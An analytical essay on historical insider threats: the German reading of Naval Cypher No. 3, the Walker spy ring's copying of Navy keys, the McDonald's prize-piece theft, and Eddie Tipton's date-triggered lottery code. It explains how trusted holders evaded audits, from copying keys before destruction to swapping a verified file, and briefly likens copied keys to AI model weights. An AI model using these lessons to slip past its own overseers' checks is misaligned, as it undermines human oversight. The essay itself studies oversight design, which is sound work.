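The Admiralty set aside Naval Cypher No. 3 for messages between the British and American navies. It came into force on 16 June 1941 but carried little traffic until October. A clerk enciphered each message by hand, first replacing each word or phrase with a four-figure group from a code book. The clerk then disguised that group with another from a separate table of 15,000 groups, which the Admiralty replaced at intervals. The indicator showed the recipient which table the clerk had used and where in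 it to start.

Suppose the book gives 1853 for "convoy" and 6204 for "escort", and the next group in the table is 4729. The clerk subtracts the book group from the table group one digit at a time without borrowing, so that 2 minus 5 gives 7. "Convoy" becomes 3976 and "escort" becomes 8525. If two clerks reach the same place in the table, an enemy can line up their messages and subtract one from the other. Here 3976 minus 8525 gives 5451, the same as 6204 minus 1853, because the table group cancels out. A solver who knows much of the book can then search for pairs of words whose book groups differ by 5451.

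Cryptographers call the number of messages that overlap in this way the "depth". A US Navy history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, cites Italian intelligence officers who said that a depth of three was usually enough to read part of a message if they had the book, and that two was sometimes enough. In December 1941 the general table for the Royal Navy's own cipher had an average depth of about sixteen, according to the Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945). No. 3 used the same kind of table.

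The Germans had first broken into this type of system in 1938, through a code they had largely reconstructed from messages the British sent in it without further encipherment. No. 3 also used special Anglo-American call signs, which made its messages easy to pick out, and the Germans could often guess the addresses. They had made substantial progress by the middle of February 1942 and were soon reading a large proportion of the convoy signals. The Admiralty's review, which drew on captured German archives and interrogations, found that at times before mid-December 1942 they read as much as 80% of the traffic they intercepted.

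| Date | Allied change | Effect on the German code-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1942 | An additional table for the Atlantic and a new indicator system | Little or none |
| 1 August 1942 | Separate halves of each table for addresses and text | Little |
| 15 December 1942 | Disguised indicators | A setback until about February 1943 |
| 10 June 1943 | Naval Cypher No. 5 replaces No. 3 | No further success with the cipher in 1943 |

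The December change made the work much more laborious. According to a German survey from January 1944 in TICOM's *Translation of Cryptanalytic Reports by OKM 4/SKL III on British Naval Systems* (1945), the navy doubled the staff working on No. 3, found this quite inadequate and then trebled it. The extra staff came from the team working on the Royal Navy's own cipher, and that work had to stop. By the spring the Germans were sometimes learning of convoy movements ten to twenty hours in advance. They also read the Admiralty's daily estimate of U-boat positions nearly every day from early February to 10 June.

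Much of what the German code-breakers read was out of date by the time they had it. *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, a Bletchley list of No. 3 messages whose contents reappeared in enemy signals, shows delays of two to twenty days. Fandom's *German code breaking in World War II* gives the 80% figure for December 1942 to May 1943, and adds that the Germans solved only a tenth of those messages in time to act. The dates are hard to reconcile with the German survey, which shows the code-breakers struggling for part of that period, but the claim about timing is plausible. Even so, a few messages read in time could let the Germans move a group of U-boats into a convoy's path.

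### Suspicion and proof

In 1941 the Admiralty told the fleet it was no longer entirely true that its best book ciphers were unbreakable if users followed a few simple rules. From America's entry into the war that December, experts in the British and American navies were gravely concerned about the security of Naval Cypher No. 3. The British also recorded individual cases of compromise before May 1943 but did not act on them.

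The Americans came to suspect Naval Cipher No. 3 by reading Enigma messages. On the night of 18 February 1943, US Navy code-breakers saw U-boat command rearrange three groups of U-boats within half an hour. The new patrol lines covered the path of convoy ON 166, which had received three orders to change course over the previous two days, all in Cipher No. 3. On 26 February, the code-breakers' Atlantic Section sent a memorandum to the headquarters of Admiral King, who commanded the US Fleet.

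The signs were stronger in March. On the 13th, the Allies ordered convoy HX 229 onto a new route. Shortly after noon the next day, U-boat command ordered a patrol line across the old route, but within seven hours it sent the same boats at high speed towards the new one. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, another chapter of the US Navy's history, notes that no U-boat had yet reported a sighting that would explain the change.

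The Atlantic Section still could not prove its case, mainly because it could not see the convoy signals. It had to fight even for daily estimates of convoy positions, and it did not receive the orders that changed their routes. To show that the Germans had read a particular signal, it needed the plain text of that signal to compare with the German message. In May it finally gained access to the convoy files. A German message had put convoy HX 237 at 43°57'N 48°25'W with a speed of 9.3 knots. An escort's report in No. 3 had given 43°56'N 48°27'W and 9.5 knots for the same time. King's headquarters accepted the evidence.

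A custody audit would not have found this leak, since the Germans did not need to steal a cipher book. To detect the leak, the Atlantic Section needed a record of what its own side had sent and the enemy's decrypted signals, but not the cipher's current keys. British and American code-breakers were well placed to obtain the decrypted signals because they were reading Enigma. German code-breakers had the same kind of opportunity every time they solved the Admiralty's estimate of U-boat positions.

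Matching texts can still mislead a checker about which cipher has failed. The Atlantic Section reported two more proofs in October and November 1943 and concluded that No. 5 was also insecure, and the British agreed. But the German survey of January 1944 describes great but unsuccessful efforts against No. 5, and the Admiralty's post-war review also found no German success against it. The Allies often sent the same information in more than one system, and the Germans had been reading a weaker naval code again since August, so the October and November information may have come from that code.

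### A checker without authority

Bletchley also studied the problem during 1941, and by the beginning of 1942 it had designed a replacement for the subtraction tables, called the stencil subtractor. The clerk laid a stencil with windows over a page of figures and used the groups that showed through. The pages changed every day, so clerks no longer enciphered messages with the same groups for weeks at a time. Trials in March 1942 went well, and the Admiralty began production immediately. But the first stencil tables did not enter service until July 1943, and the joint Anglo-American cipher did not use them until the end of that year.

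The Germans later worked out how the stencil system operated, and the Admiralty's review credited them with an "astonishingly high degree of skill and ingenuity". They did this by attacking old messages in a code whose book they already largely knew, and they could not follow the traffic after the book changed. Bletchley had therefore designed a secure system more than a year before convoys could use it.

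A mistake over indicators suggests that a checker needs the power to block changes. On 20 January 1941 the Admiralty began to disguise the starting points of messages in the Royal Navy's own cipher. For about four weeks the Germans could read nothing in it, and afterwards they read barely a tenth as much as before. On 1 September the Admiralty replaced the disguise with a new system that it expected to be better. The Germans soon recovered most of what they had lost, and the Admiralty did not bring the disguise back until 15 December 1942. A trial attack like the one the American army arranged for its Potomac Code in 1918 might have shown the error before the new system came into use, and a checker with the power to block the change could have insisted on one.

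But the power to block would not have produced a replacement for No. 3, because the Admiralty had no spare edition. Giving No. 3 to the joint service had already forced it to keep the Royal Navy's own No. 2 in use for longer than it wanted. It tried to spread the traffic over more tables by replacing No. 3's tables more often, every fifteen days from September 1942 and every ten from February 1943, and judged that it could not print and distribute them any faster. By April 1943 it considered a new book much overdue. It had already planned to introduce No. 5 for British use on 1 June, so the American proof in May probably did not speed up the printing, although it may have helped to settle the change for joint use.

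Withdrawing No. 3 earlier would also have left the two navies without a common high-grade cipher for convoys. The US Navy had a secure machine but refused on security grounds to supply it to the British in 1941, and could not have built enough for British ships anyway. Keeping the machine within one navy meant fewer people could lose it, but left convoy messages in a weaker system. A joint cipher machine came into use in the North Atlantic only on 1 November 1943.

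Bletchley had no control over the Admiralty's presses, and the Admiralty could not dictate which ciphers the US Navy used. In May 1943 the Admiralty asked the US Navy Department to let American escorts in the North Atlantic use the standard British books and one-time pads, which are tables that the sender uses only once. The Navy Department refused, and the Admiralty reluctantly dropped the proposal.

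## The Walker spy ring and the US Navy's key lists

From the late 1960s until 1985, John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold the Soviet Union the keys to the Navy's cipher machines. The Soviets therefore did not have to work anything out from intercepted messages, as German code-breakers had done with the Admiralty's tables. Walker and his friend Jerry Whitworth were among those the Navy trusted to hold the keys. They copied key cards and then destroyed the originals, as the rules required, so the number of cards was always correct. Walker's former wife exposed them, not an inventory or inspection.

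### The path of a key list

A Navy cipher machine of this period had a fixed design and settings, called the key, that changed every day. As with Enigma, secrecy depended on the daily key. It came on printed lists or on cards that an operator fed into the machine. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Case Jury Gets Look at Military Secrets Scrambler* describes one such machine, which jurors saw at Whitworth's trial, as a box with plugs, dials and a slot for the cards.

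The National Security Agency (NSA) produced the keys. Dillon, Fox and colleagues (1992) described the rest of the chain in *The Communications Security Material System*, as it stood when they were students at a Marine Corps communications school. NSA shipped the keys to the Navy's central office for such material, which entered them in the Navy's system and sent them to an issuing office in Norfolk or San Diego. The issuing office supplied each account, meaning a ship, station or unit that held keys. A custodian there stored the keys and gave them to the operators. The route was probably much the same in Walker's time, although some offices may have been different.

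The US Army Signal School's undated booklet *Control of Cryptomaterial* explains how central accounting worked in the Army. Each registered item had its own number. Custodians reported when they transferred or destroyed an item, and they periodically reported what they still held. A central office of record tracked every item from its arrival to its destruction. A departing custodian counted everything with his successor and could not leave until the office had cleared the account. One command kept these central records, supplied most of the material and inspected the accounts, so the Army had combined the distributor and the auditor at the top of the chain.

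The Navy had a similar routine. *The Bottom Line*, an undated training slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists an inventory every six months, a destruction report every month and a spot check by the commanding officer every quarter. The table combines these descriptions of the Navy's system from different years.

| Step | Who did it | Who counted or inspected |
|---|---|---|
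| Production | NSA | The Navy's central office entered the material when it arrived |
| Issue | The central office and its two issuing offices | The receiving account signed for the material |
| Storage | The account's custodian | The account took an inventory every six months, and the commanding officer made spot checks |
| Use | Radio operators | Each watch counted the keys when it took over from the last |
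| Destruction | The custodian or an operator | The account sent in a monthly report |

All of these checks test whether the number of items in an account's safe equals the number it has received minus the number it has passed on or destroyed. If a ship has received twelve key lists, passed on two and destroyed six, an inspector should find four. If he finds three, someone has lost or stolen a list, and the central office can replace that edition throughout the fleet.

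### Two trusted holders

Walker began spying while a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarine force in Norfolk. According to USNI News (2014), he photocopied a document there in October 1967, pocketed the copy and drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day. A declassified NSA history released through the National Archives dates his first contact with the Soviets to January 1968.

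In 1970 Walker was the chief instructor at a school for Navy radiomen in San Diego, where he met Whitworth. He recruited Whitworth in September 1974. Whitworth had left the Navy by then, and he rejoined to steal messages and keys. Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 and afterwards served as the go-between. Judge Boochever's 1988 appeal opinion in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Jerry Alfred Whitworth, Defendant-appellant* describes Whitworth's career in detail.

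| Period | Whitworth's post | His position | Deliveries to Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | Diego Garcia, Indian Ocean | Supervisor of the technical control facility | 1 |
| 1976–78 | USS Constellation, aircraft carrier | Supervisor of cipher equipment and keys | 7 |
| 1978–79 | USS Niagara Falls, supply ship | Chief radioman and custodian of keys used on a number of ships | 4 |
| 1979–82 | Naval Air Station, Alameda, California | Head of the telecommunications centre for most of the period | 6 |
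| 1982–83 | USS Enterprise, aircraft carrier | Communications work | 1 |

Whitworth therefore made at least 19 deliveries from five posts. If these posts followed the schedule on the training slide, they held more than fifteen inventories in that time. The payments Boochever listed total $332,000, which matches the government's figure in the pretrial press report *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*. The National Archives history gives about $400,000 for Whitworth and more than a million for Walker.

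Whitworth's duties on the Niagara Falls gave him an ordinary reason to open the safe and handle any key in it. At Alameda he photographed cipher material in the car park, in a van that the Soviets had put $10,000 towards. Evidently he could take the material out of the building without anyone stopping him.

The two men supplied keys for several systems, most importantly the KW-7, which protected two-way teletype messages between ships and the shore, and the KW-37, which protected the broadcast from shore stations to the whole fleet. They also supplied keys for the KL-47 and KG-13. Walker frequently denied providing keys for Nestor, a family of voice scramblers that American forces used in Vietnam, but later admitted it.

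Major Laura Heath, a US Army officer, wrote a master's thesis in 2005 on how Walker exploited the fleet broadcast. In the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009), she asked why the system was so defenceless against "one rogue sailor, acting alone". In comments on an earlier post by Schneier (2005), former Navy operators criticised the thesis for saying that the broadcast used the KW-7 when it used the KW-37. They seem to be right, since the KW-37 is also the broadcast machine in the NSA history. But Walker sold keys for both machines, and the Navy accounted for both sets of keys, so the mistake barely weakens her argument about custody.

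### Why the inventories balanced

The person responsible for a key had 72 hours to destroy it after it expired. According to the National Archives history, Walker or Whitworth copied the cards during that time and then destroyed them. The copies went to the Soviets every few months.

In the example of the ship with twelve key lists, the numbers stay the same if the custodian photographs all twelve. The ship has still received twelve, transferred two and destroyed six, and the inspector still finds four in the safe. An honest auditor from a separate office could count those four, compare their serial numbers with the central records and correctly report that the account was in order.

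The destruction reports had the same weakness. A custodian could have kept a card and reported that he had burned it. A second signature protects against this if the witness actually watches the card burn. Walker did destroy the cards, so he didn't need to lie about that, and a witness could have signed the report in good faith without knowing what he had done with them over the previous three days.

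Heath also concluded that the audits were incapable "even in theory" of detecting illicit copying, according to the part of her abstract on the blog Whitecaps (2005). More frequent counts would therefore not have helped. Moving the auditors to a more independent office would not have helped either, unless they had also changed what they looked for.

In May 1984 Whitworth began writing anonymous letters to the FBI, offering to expose the ring in return for immunity. He backed out in his last letter, in August, partly because he thought there was only an extremely remote chance that anyone would learn of his part if he kept quiet. He still had his own copies of messages from the Enterprise. Months after retiring from the Navy, he had photographed them again because the Soviets complained that his earlier photographs were out of focus.

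Walker's former wife, Barbara, had known about his spying since shortly after it began, and she reported him to the FBI in November 1984. The FBI did nothing until agents in Norfolk took an interest and asked NSA to help them interpret his Navy file. The FBI arrested him in May 1985, after he left a package of classified documents for the Soviets beside a country road in Maryland.

The counts were still useful for detecting lost keys. During the Gulf War of 1991, American forces shared a package of keys for joint operations. Dillon and colleagues reported that units lost some of this material, and each loss forced everyone using the package to change to a new edition. The changes were a serious nuisance, and after several losses the Marines went back to their own keys for internal messages. But commanders knew which edition they had lost and could replace it. After Walker's arrest, by contrast,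 the Navy had to consider every key that he or Whitworth could have copied since the late 1960s.

### What NSA suspected

NSA had some warning. In the late 1960s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, and NSA received information that twenty of its agents were working full time on North Americans. Before NSA knew about Walker, a high-level NSA study under David Boak concluded that keys were highly vulnerable to compromise and that the government should make every effort to guard them better.

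NSA's specialists also found a flaw in the way the Navy used its machines. The Navy had only two basic networks, one for the Atlantic and one for the Pacific, which carried an enormous number of messages. Above a certain volume, an enemy might be able to solve the KW-7 and KW-37 without a stolen key. The Navy routinely exceeded that volume by a factor of six. NSA's technicians feared that the Navy would never change its habits, so they began to design a circuit board that would protect the KW-7 even at the existing volumes.

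This was a good strength test. NSA both conducted it and produced the keys, so combining those two duties had not stopped it from finding a fault. But the new board would not have stopped Walker, who was supplying the keys themselves. NSA also had limited power over the Navy's networks, much as Bletchley Park could not control the Admiralty's printing.

Heath argued that the Navy's system had spread responsibility for security among many organisations, which allowed gaps to develop. Dividing duties does carry this risk. NSA knew that keys were at risk, the Navy's central office had the records, and individual commands supervised the custodians, but apparently none of them made sure that a custodian could not be alone with a key. Still, a single office would also have missed the copying if it had relied on the same counts. Merging the offices would have closed the gap in the Navy's checks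 only if the new chief had noticed it.

### The damage

Most of the keys that Walker sold had already expired, but the Soviets could record the Navy's enciphered messages and read them when the keys arrived. To do this, they also needed a cipher machine or a good copy of one. In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, with a working KW-7 cipher machine aboard. According to the National Archives history, there is ample indirect evidence, but no direct evidence, that the machine went to a research centre near Moscow.

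An expert witness at Whitworth's trial testified that the damage could "significantly, if not irrevocably, tilt the very strategic balance" on which American survival depended. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985 and then returned to the Soviet Union, claimed that thousands of people had worked on the material and deciphered more than a million messages. Nobody has confirmed this. In 1994 a Russian source who said he had led the work told the Americans that he had only 25 people and their daily output was low.

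These accounts differ greatly, and both men may have had reasons to exaggerate or play down the work. The keys gave the Soviets the means to read a great deal, but how much they actually read is uncertain. The Navy's signals intelligence units used separate keys that nobody in the ring had clearance for, so the Soviets probably could not read those units' messages.

### The remedies

Before the Walker case, the Navy's rules let one person have access to keys alone. The Navy then introduced two-person integrity, and the NSA history records a decision in 1988 to emphasise it. Under the rules Dillon and colleagues described in 1992, two people had to sign for the material when it arrived, and two had to destroy it. In between, it had to be under a double lock or the constant watch of two people with the right clearances. The two-person rule also applied when operators put a key into a machine.

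This dealt with the weakness Walker had exploited, because it covered the three days before destruction as well as the destruction itself. A custodian could no longer take out a card and photograph it without someone else there. He would have to recruit that person or rely on their carelessness. Walker had recruited people, including his brother and son, but Whitworth would have needed a willing partner at each of his five posts, and any of them might have reported him.

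The rule was hard to follow. A retired Navy cryptologist, commenting on Schneier's post, recalled that his command divided everyone into two groups, one with the combination to the safe's outer lock and the other with the combination to the inner lock. Someone from each group had to be available at all times, which he called a scheduling nightmare. Ground troops found it even harder to provide the people and the safes, and by 1992 the Navy's central office had granted waivers to tactical units. Their keys were therefore less protected from a dishonest holder than keys at a permanent base.

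Tamper-evident packaging addresses a different weakness, which is that accounts hold keys in reserve before they are used. In 1992 a Marine Corps account held one month of keys in use and three months in reserve, so a spy could have copied keys for messages that nobody had sent yet. A seal that nobody could open and replace unnoticed would show an inspector that someone had looked at the reserve keys early. But seals would have done little about Walker's usual method, because he copied cards after their day of use, when an operator had already had a good reason to open the package.

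The Walker case also led to demands for faster progress on electronic keying. NSA promised to speed up the replacement of older machines with the KG-84, which could receive its keys electronically. In over-the-air rekeying, a station enciphers the new key and sends it by radio, and the receiving machine loads it. This leaves fewer key cards for a custodian to photograph and fewer people handling them in transit. The Army used this method for some systems in the Gulf War, while Marine custodians drove miles across the desert to collect paper keys.

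Electronic delivery still leaves a secret to protect. Someone has to put the first key into the machine, and an enemy who has the key that protects the radio delivery can record the signal and recover the new key. An electronic key, like the weights of an AI model, can also be copied without changing the original, so counting electronic keys does not detect copying any more than counting cards does.

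Other reforms reduced the value of each key or the chance of trusting the wrong person. The Navy broke up its two large networks, so a stolen key could decrypt fewer messages. Heath had described the Navy's personnel investigations as cursory and frequently delayed. Walter Deeley, NSA's head of communications security, brought back a special clearance requiring a polygraph test for people who worked with ciphers. Such a test might deter some spies, but it can miss a liar and wrongly implicate an honest person, so it is a poor substitute for having a second person present.

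### The division of duties in the 2017 rules

The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) is a detailed public manual for handling paper and electronic keys. It lists NSA and a central facility for electronic keys separately from the Navy's offices. Within the Navy, an issuing office is responsible for distribution, and each command with an account has a manager, at least one alternate and witnesses. The Naval Communications Security Material System, the Navy's central office for this work, helps set up new accounts and receives proposed changes to the manual.

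The audit teams cover the Atlantic, Pacific and European regions and, judging by their title, belong to the central office of record. They are therefore separate from the account manager whose safe they inspect, but not from the wider system that keeps the records. The manual also provides for training visits before an audit. If the same teams make both visits, they can correct mistakes early but may later have to judge practices they taught.

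The U.S. Navy's *EKMS 3E* (2017) sets out the inspection requirements. It applies to the accounts and their superior commands, and fleet commanders can add requirements. Proposed changes to this manual go to the same central office that receives comments on the handling rules. This should keep the two sets of rules consistent, but if the office overlooks a risk in one, it could easily overlook it in the other.

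Under the 2017 manual, a local computer and key processor can generate, distribute, account for and destroy electronic keys, which brings several duties together again. An auditor therefore has to look at who controls the computer, and the manual has separate entries for its administrator, its passwords and the processor's PINs. The manual also keeps two-person integrity, with some exceptions, and requires accounts to report violations. An auditor can learn from such a report that someone was alone with a key, even when no key is missing.

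## Frauds by two heads of security who also handled the secret

After the Walker case, the US Navy required a second person to be present when anyone handled its keys. McDonald's prize games had a similar rule in the 1990s for their most valuable winning pieces, but the games' head of security stole them anyway. By 2005, the head of information security at an American lottery association had begun rigging the computers that picked winning numbers, although an outside firm had examined their software. Both men guarded a secret that they also helped to produce or deliver.

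### How a winning game piece reached a restaurant

McDonald's customers collected game pieces from drink cups, fry boxes and newspaper inserts. Most winning pieces were worth some food or a little cash, but a few were worth a car, a holiday or as much as $1 million. McDonald's hired an outside company, Simon Marketing, to develop and run the games.

The fullest account of the controls is the *Affidavit of Richard J. Dent*, which the FBI agent leading the case swore in support of the first arrests. Simon hired a secure printing company, Dittler Brothers, which printed the pieces in two runs. The low-value pieces from the first run went to newspaper publishers and packaging distributors in the ordinary way. The second run produced the high-value pieces, which someone from Dittler, an accountant and Jerome Jacobson of Simon jointly controlled during printing. Simon had hired the accountant's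 firm, one of the five largest in the country, to monitor the distribution.

After printing, Dittler gave up control of the high-value pieces. Jacobson and the accountant then travelled with them to regional publishers and distribution centres, where they were supposed to place the pieces at random among the other inserts and packaging.

Jacobson was Simon's director of security. According to Judge Hill's 2004 appeal opinion in *United States of America versus George Chandler*, he was also responsible for distributing the high-value pieces. He therefore kept and distributed the secret material and was also the company's main checker of its security.

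### Why the accountant did not stop him

Dent had to work covertly and could not find out exactly how the pieces travelled, so his affidavit does not explain how Jacobson got them past the accountant. But the arrangement had several weaknesses, whichever method he used.

The accountant was watching a Simon employee, but Simon paid the accountant's firm, and an accountant who noticed something odd would naturally have reported it to Simon's director of security. The same accountant had done the job for at least five years. The accountant was not among the eight people whom the FBI arrested first, and Dent did not accuse the accountant of anything. But someone who has often made the same trip with a trusted colleague will probably watch him less closely. Rotating the accountants would have reduced this risk.

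Joint custody also works only if neither person is ever alone with the material, which is hard to arrange on a long journey. The Navy required a double lock for times when this wasn't possible. Sealed envelopes provide some of the same protection, but they do little against a thief who can get replacement seals, and a head of security often keeps the seals.

Nobody could easily check the pieces after they were distributed either. If Jacobson and the accountant did their job properly, no one knew which cup or newspaper held the $1 million piece, so no inspector could count the winning pieces in the restaurants. Counting the claimed prizes would not have helped, because each game generally had two $1 million prizes, and the total was correct if Jacobson stole both pieces and found two people to redeem them. The Navy's inventories had similarly balanced while Walker was copying its keys.

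McDonald's was poorly placed to notice the fraud. When Dent asked how Simon protected the pieces, Robert Holm, McDonald's director of global security, had to contact Simon to learn the general method and who was involved. In a statement on the day of the arrests, McDonald's (2001) described Simon as the outside company responsible for game security. Because McDonald's had handed the whole job to Simon, Simon decided whether to divide the duties.

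### How the FBI found the fraud

Estimates of the fraud's length and value grew after the first arrests. The Department of Justice's *Eight Arrested for Defrauding McDonald's Corp. and Its Customers* (2001) announced those arrests on 21 August 2001, and the Attorney General said that day that the scheme had begun as early as 1995. CBS News' *McBusted!* put the value of the prizes at more than $13 million. Fox News' *Twenty One Indicted in McDonalds Monopoly Scheme* reported that a grand jury indictment in September 2001 traced the thefts to the late 1980s and put their value at more than $20 million. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018), which summarises a later investigation by the journalist Jeff Maysh, gives a total of more than $24 million between 1989 and 2001.

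The FBI learned of the fraud from an informer, who said that a group of relatives and friends had been winning prizes with pieces from a man they knew as "Uncle Jerry", who supposedly got them from someone with ties to the printer. Dent compared the informer's account with a list of winners from McDonald's. One man had won a Dodge Viper, his father-in-law had won $1 million, and two of his brothers-in-law had won $100,000 and $1 million. Dent had a suspect when Holm reported that a man named Jerry Jacobson placed the winning pieces.

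McDonald's might have spotted the pattern earlier, but it would have been difficult because in-laws often have different surnames and the winners lied about where they lived. Ronald Hughey, who lived in South Carolina, got a Tennessee driving licence and telephone line about a month before he claimed $1 million in April 2001. Dent believed that Hughey wanted to avoid suspicion because someone from his part of South Carolina had already won.

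The FBI watched the next game as it happened, tapping the telephones of Jacobson and two recruiters. McDonald's delayed two prize cheques, which led the conspirators to discuss the delay on the telephone. On 30 July McDonald's rang Dent to say that someone had claimed $1 million. Before McDonald's gave him the name, Dent asked whether the winner was John Davis of Granbury, Texas, and it was.

The tapped calls also showed how the group planned to divide a $500,000 prize. Jacobson was to receive $70,000, and the recruiter and the woman who claimed the prize were to get $90,000 each. Much of the rest was for tax. Some earlier winners had mortgaged their homes to pay Jacobson before he would release a piece.

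Jacobson protected himself by keeping his accomplices apart. He testified that he had ten recruiters, who did not know one another, and that he had not told them about the thefts. The recruiters found people to claim the prizes, who did not know about Jacobson. Prosecutors had indicted 51 people by late 2001, according to TribLive's *18 more indicted in McDonalds game scam* (2001). They had charged a single conspiracy, but Hill's court found that they had proved at most several separate ones. It compared the scheme to a wheel with spokes but no rim, since only Jacobson connected the groups.

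The opinion also shows why prize claims were a weak check. McDonald's rules did not explicitly forbid players to give game pieces to others before claiming, and people traded pieces on eBay and on the company's own website. A claimant who had got a piece from a friend might therefore be honest. Dent's informer could identify the dishonest claimants, which was not possible from the claim forms.

### Who built and checked the lottery's number generators

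The Multi-State Lottery Association is a non-profit organisation in Iowa that runs games for its member state lotteries. One of these games was Hot Lotto, in which players chose five numbers from 1 to 47 and one from 1 to 19. The association picked the winning numbers with a random number generator, a computer that replaces the traditional machine full of numbered balls. It also supplied generators to state lotteries for their own games.

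The secret in a lottery is the next set of winning numbers, which nobody should know before the draw. Eddie Tipton, the association's information security director, gave himself a way to know them.

A technical consultant to Wisconsin's lottery said that Tipton wrote the software for the generators the state bought. The consultant's account is in Dorinda Freymiller's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), which a Wisconsin state investigator swore against Tipton and his friend Robert Rhodes. Tipton and a colleague helped deliver three generators to Wisconsin in autumn 2004. He sometimes had remote access to maintain them, helped update their software in late 2007, and was present for a few of the lottery's security audits.

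According to *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (Culler, 2017), a lawsuit on behalf of players, the association also developed common security standards for its members and inspected the sites of lottery suppliers. It therefore checked other suppliers while supplying generators itself.

Herb Delahanty, a consultant who later examined Wisconsin's generators, said the association would have had to submit the code of a new generator for external verification before the state used it. He compared the code in the generators with the code that the association would have submitted, and found that one file was different. The outside firm had approved a harmless version of that file.

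Investigators heard two versions of how this happened. Don Smith, an Iowa state agent, wrote in an affidavit that someone had installed the altered code after a security firm audited the machine, according to *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*. Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had described compiling the code, or turning it into a runnable program, in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online. In this account, Tipton then secretly substituted his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the genuine one. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and a careful forger can make a different file match a simple one.

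Rhodes gave his account under an agreement with prosecutors and was repeating what Tipton had told him, so it is less reliable than Delahanty's comparison of the files. In either version, the check failed because nobody had properly verified that the installed software matched the inspected copy.

### The three days in the altered file

On most days the altered generators worked normally. The changed file took over only if the draw was held after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was also the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December in a non-leap year). It then calculated the winning numbers from things Tipton could know in advance, such as the machine's name and the game's range of numbers.

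A game with two draws a week has about 104 draws a year. Three fixed dates fall on a Wednesday or Saturday a little less than once a year on average, so the file affected fewer than one draw in a hundred. Someone who tested the altered generator on an ordinary day would have seen nothing wrong, even after millions of trial draws.

A different test might have worked. Delahanty recreated the conditions of the four suspect Wisconsin draws on the original machines and each time got the numbers that had won years earlier. A tester who set the clock to the evening of 29 December in a suitable year and ran the draw twice would probably have got the same supposedly random numbers both times. But the tester would have had to run the installed program and think to try different dates.

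The table shows the draws that investigators or the players' lawsuit identified.

| Date | Game | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2005 | Colorado Lotto | Tipton's brother was connected to a $568,990 prize |
| 29 December 2007 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot, worth $783,257 in cash after tax |
| 22 November 2008 | Wisconsin Megabucks | The altered file chose the numbers |
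| 27 May 2009 | Wisconsin Megabucks | The altered file chose the numbers |
| 29 December 2010 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Rhodes had the winning numbers but did not play them |
| 29 December 2010 | Kansas 2x2 | Tipton bought two winning tickets worth $44,000 |
| 29 December 2010 | Hot Lotto | Tipton bought the ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot |
| 23 November 2011 | Oklahoma draw | An apparent associate of Tipton received $907,715 |

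(The 2008 draw fell on 22 November because 2008 was a leap year. The lawsuit dates the May draw to 2008, but the state's complaint gives 2009, which fits the rule in the file.)

Tipton could not predict a single set of numbers with certainty. In 2007 he gave Rhodes several index cards covered with possible combinations and told him to play them all, probably partly because Wisconsin kept two generators in use and the result depended on which one the staff chose. In 2010 Rhodes had second thoughts while buying tickets and skipped some combinations, one of which won.

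All six prizes that investigators linked to Tipton came from draws on 23 November or 29 December. A list of winners from every state might have revealed this pattern, but each state lottery mainly had reason to look at its own winners. The association, where Tipton was security director, was better placed to compare winners across states.

### How the Hot Lotto ticket exposed Tipton

As an employee of the association, Tipton could not legally play the lottery in Iowa, but on 23 December 2010 he bought the Hot Lotto ticket himself, at a Des Moines petrol station that had a security camera. He then needed someone else to claim the prize. According to Rhodes, Tipton considered asking his brother but was worried because the FBI had already interviewed him about the Colorado win. Tipton gave the ticket to Rhodes, who tried to have it redeemed through other people.

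Midpage, a legal research site, describes what followed in its summary of the Iowa Supreme Court's 2017 decision. In November 2011 investigators learned of a false claimant, Philip Johnston. On 29 December a trust claimed the jackpot. Its lawyer handed in the ticket hours before the one-year deadline, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Jackpot-fixing investigation expands to more state lotteries*, and the trust said it benefited a corporation in Belize. The trust withdrew the claim in January 2012. The lottery never paid, and about $10.8 million in cash went back to the member lotteries, according to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper.

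Wisconsin had paid the 2007 prize to Rhodes's company after a court ordered it to. Iowa's lottery still had the ticket and could trace it to the shop that sold it. But investigators did not release the shop's video until October 2014. A tip from Maine then identified Tipton, and prosecutors charged him in January 2015.

At that stage the evidence that he had rigged the draw was circumstantial. He had entered the room with the generators on 20 November 2010, the camera recordings from that day had gaps, and someone had later wiped the machines. Prosecutors argued that he had installed a self-deleting program. A jury convicted him of tampering with the draw and fraudulently trying to redeem the ticket.

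Wisconsin had kept its three old generators in locked storage since retiring them in 2013. State investigators seized them in September 2015, and Delahanty reported on the altered file the following January. The machines should have had this kind of strength test before they went into use, and it was possible in 2015 only because another organisation had kept them out of Tipton's reach.

The delay nearly let Tipton escape punishment in Iowa. In June 2017 the state's Supreme Court dismissed the tampering charge because prosecutors had brought it too late, and it ordered a new trial on the other charge. The court found that the state had spent more than three years on leads it could have followed sooner (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). By then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to a wider charge covering his other frauds. In August a judge sentenced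 him to up to 25 years in prison, and he had to repay $2.2 million, according to The Gazette. Lottery officials said they had since tightened their procedures and separation of duties, and Iowa's lottery bought a new drawing system.

### Two outside checkers that failed

Both frauds got past an outside checker, but the checkers had different weaknesses. The accountant was close enough to the secret to have seen a theft, but worked for Jacobson's employer and relied on Jacobson's honesty during the journey. The firm that examined the lottery software could work apart from Tipton, but it missed the altered behaviour because the file it approved did not contain it. The firm also depended on the association to supply the code it examined.

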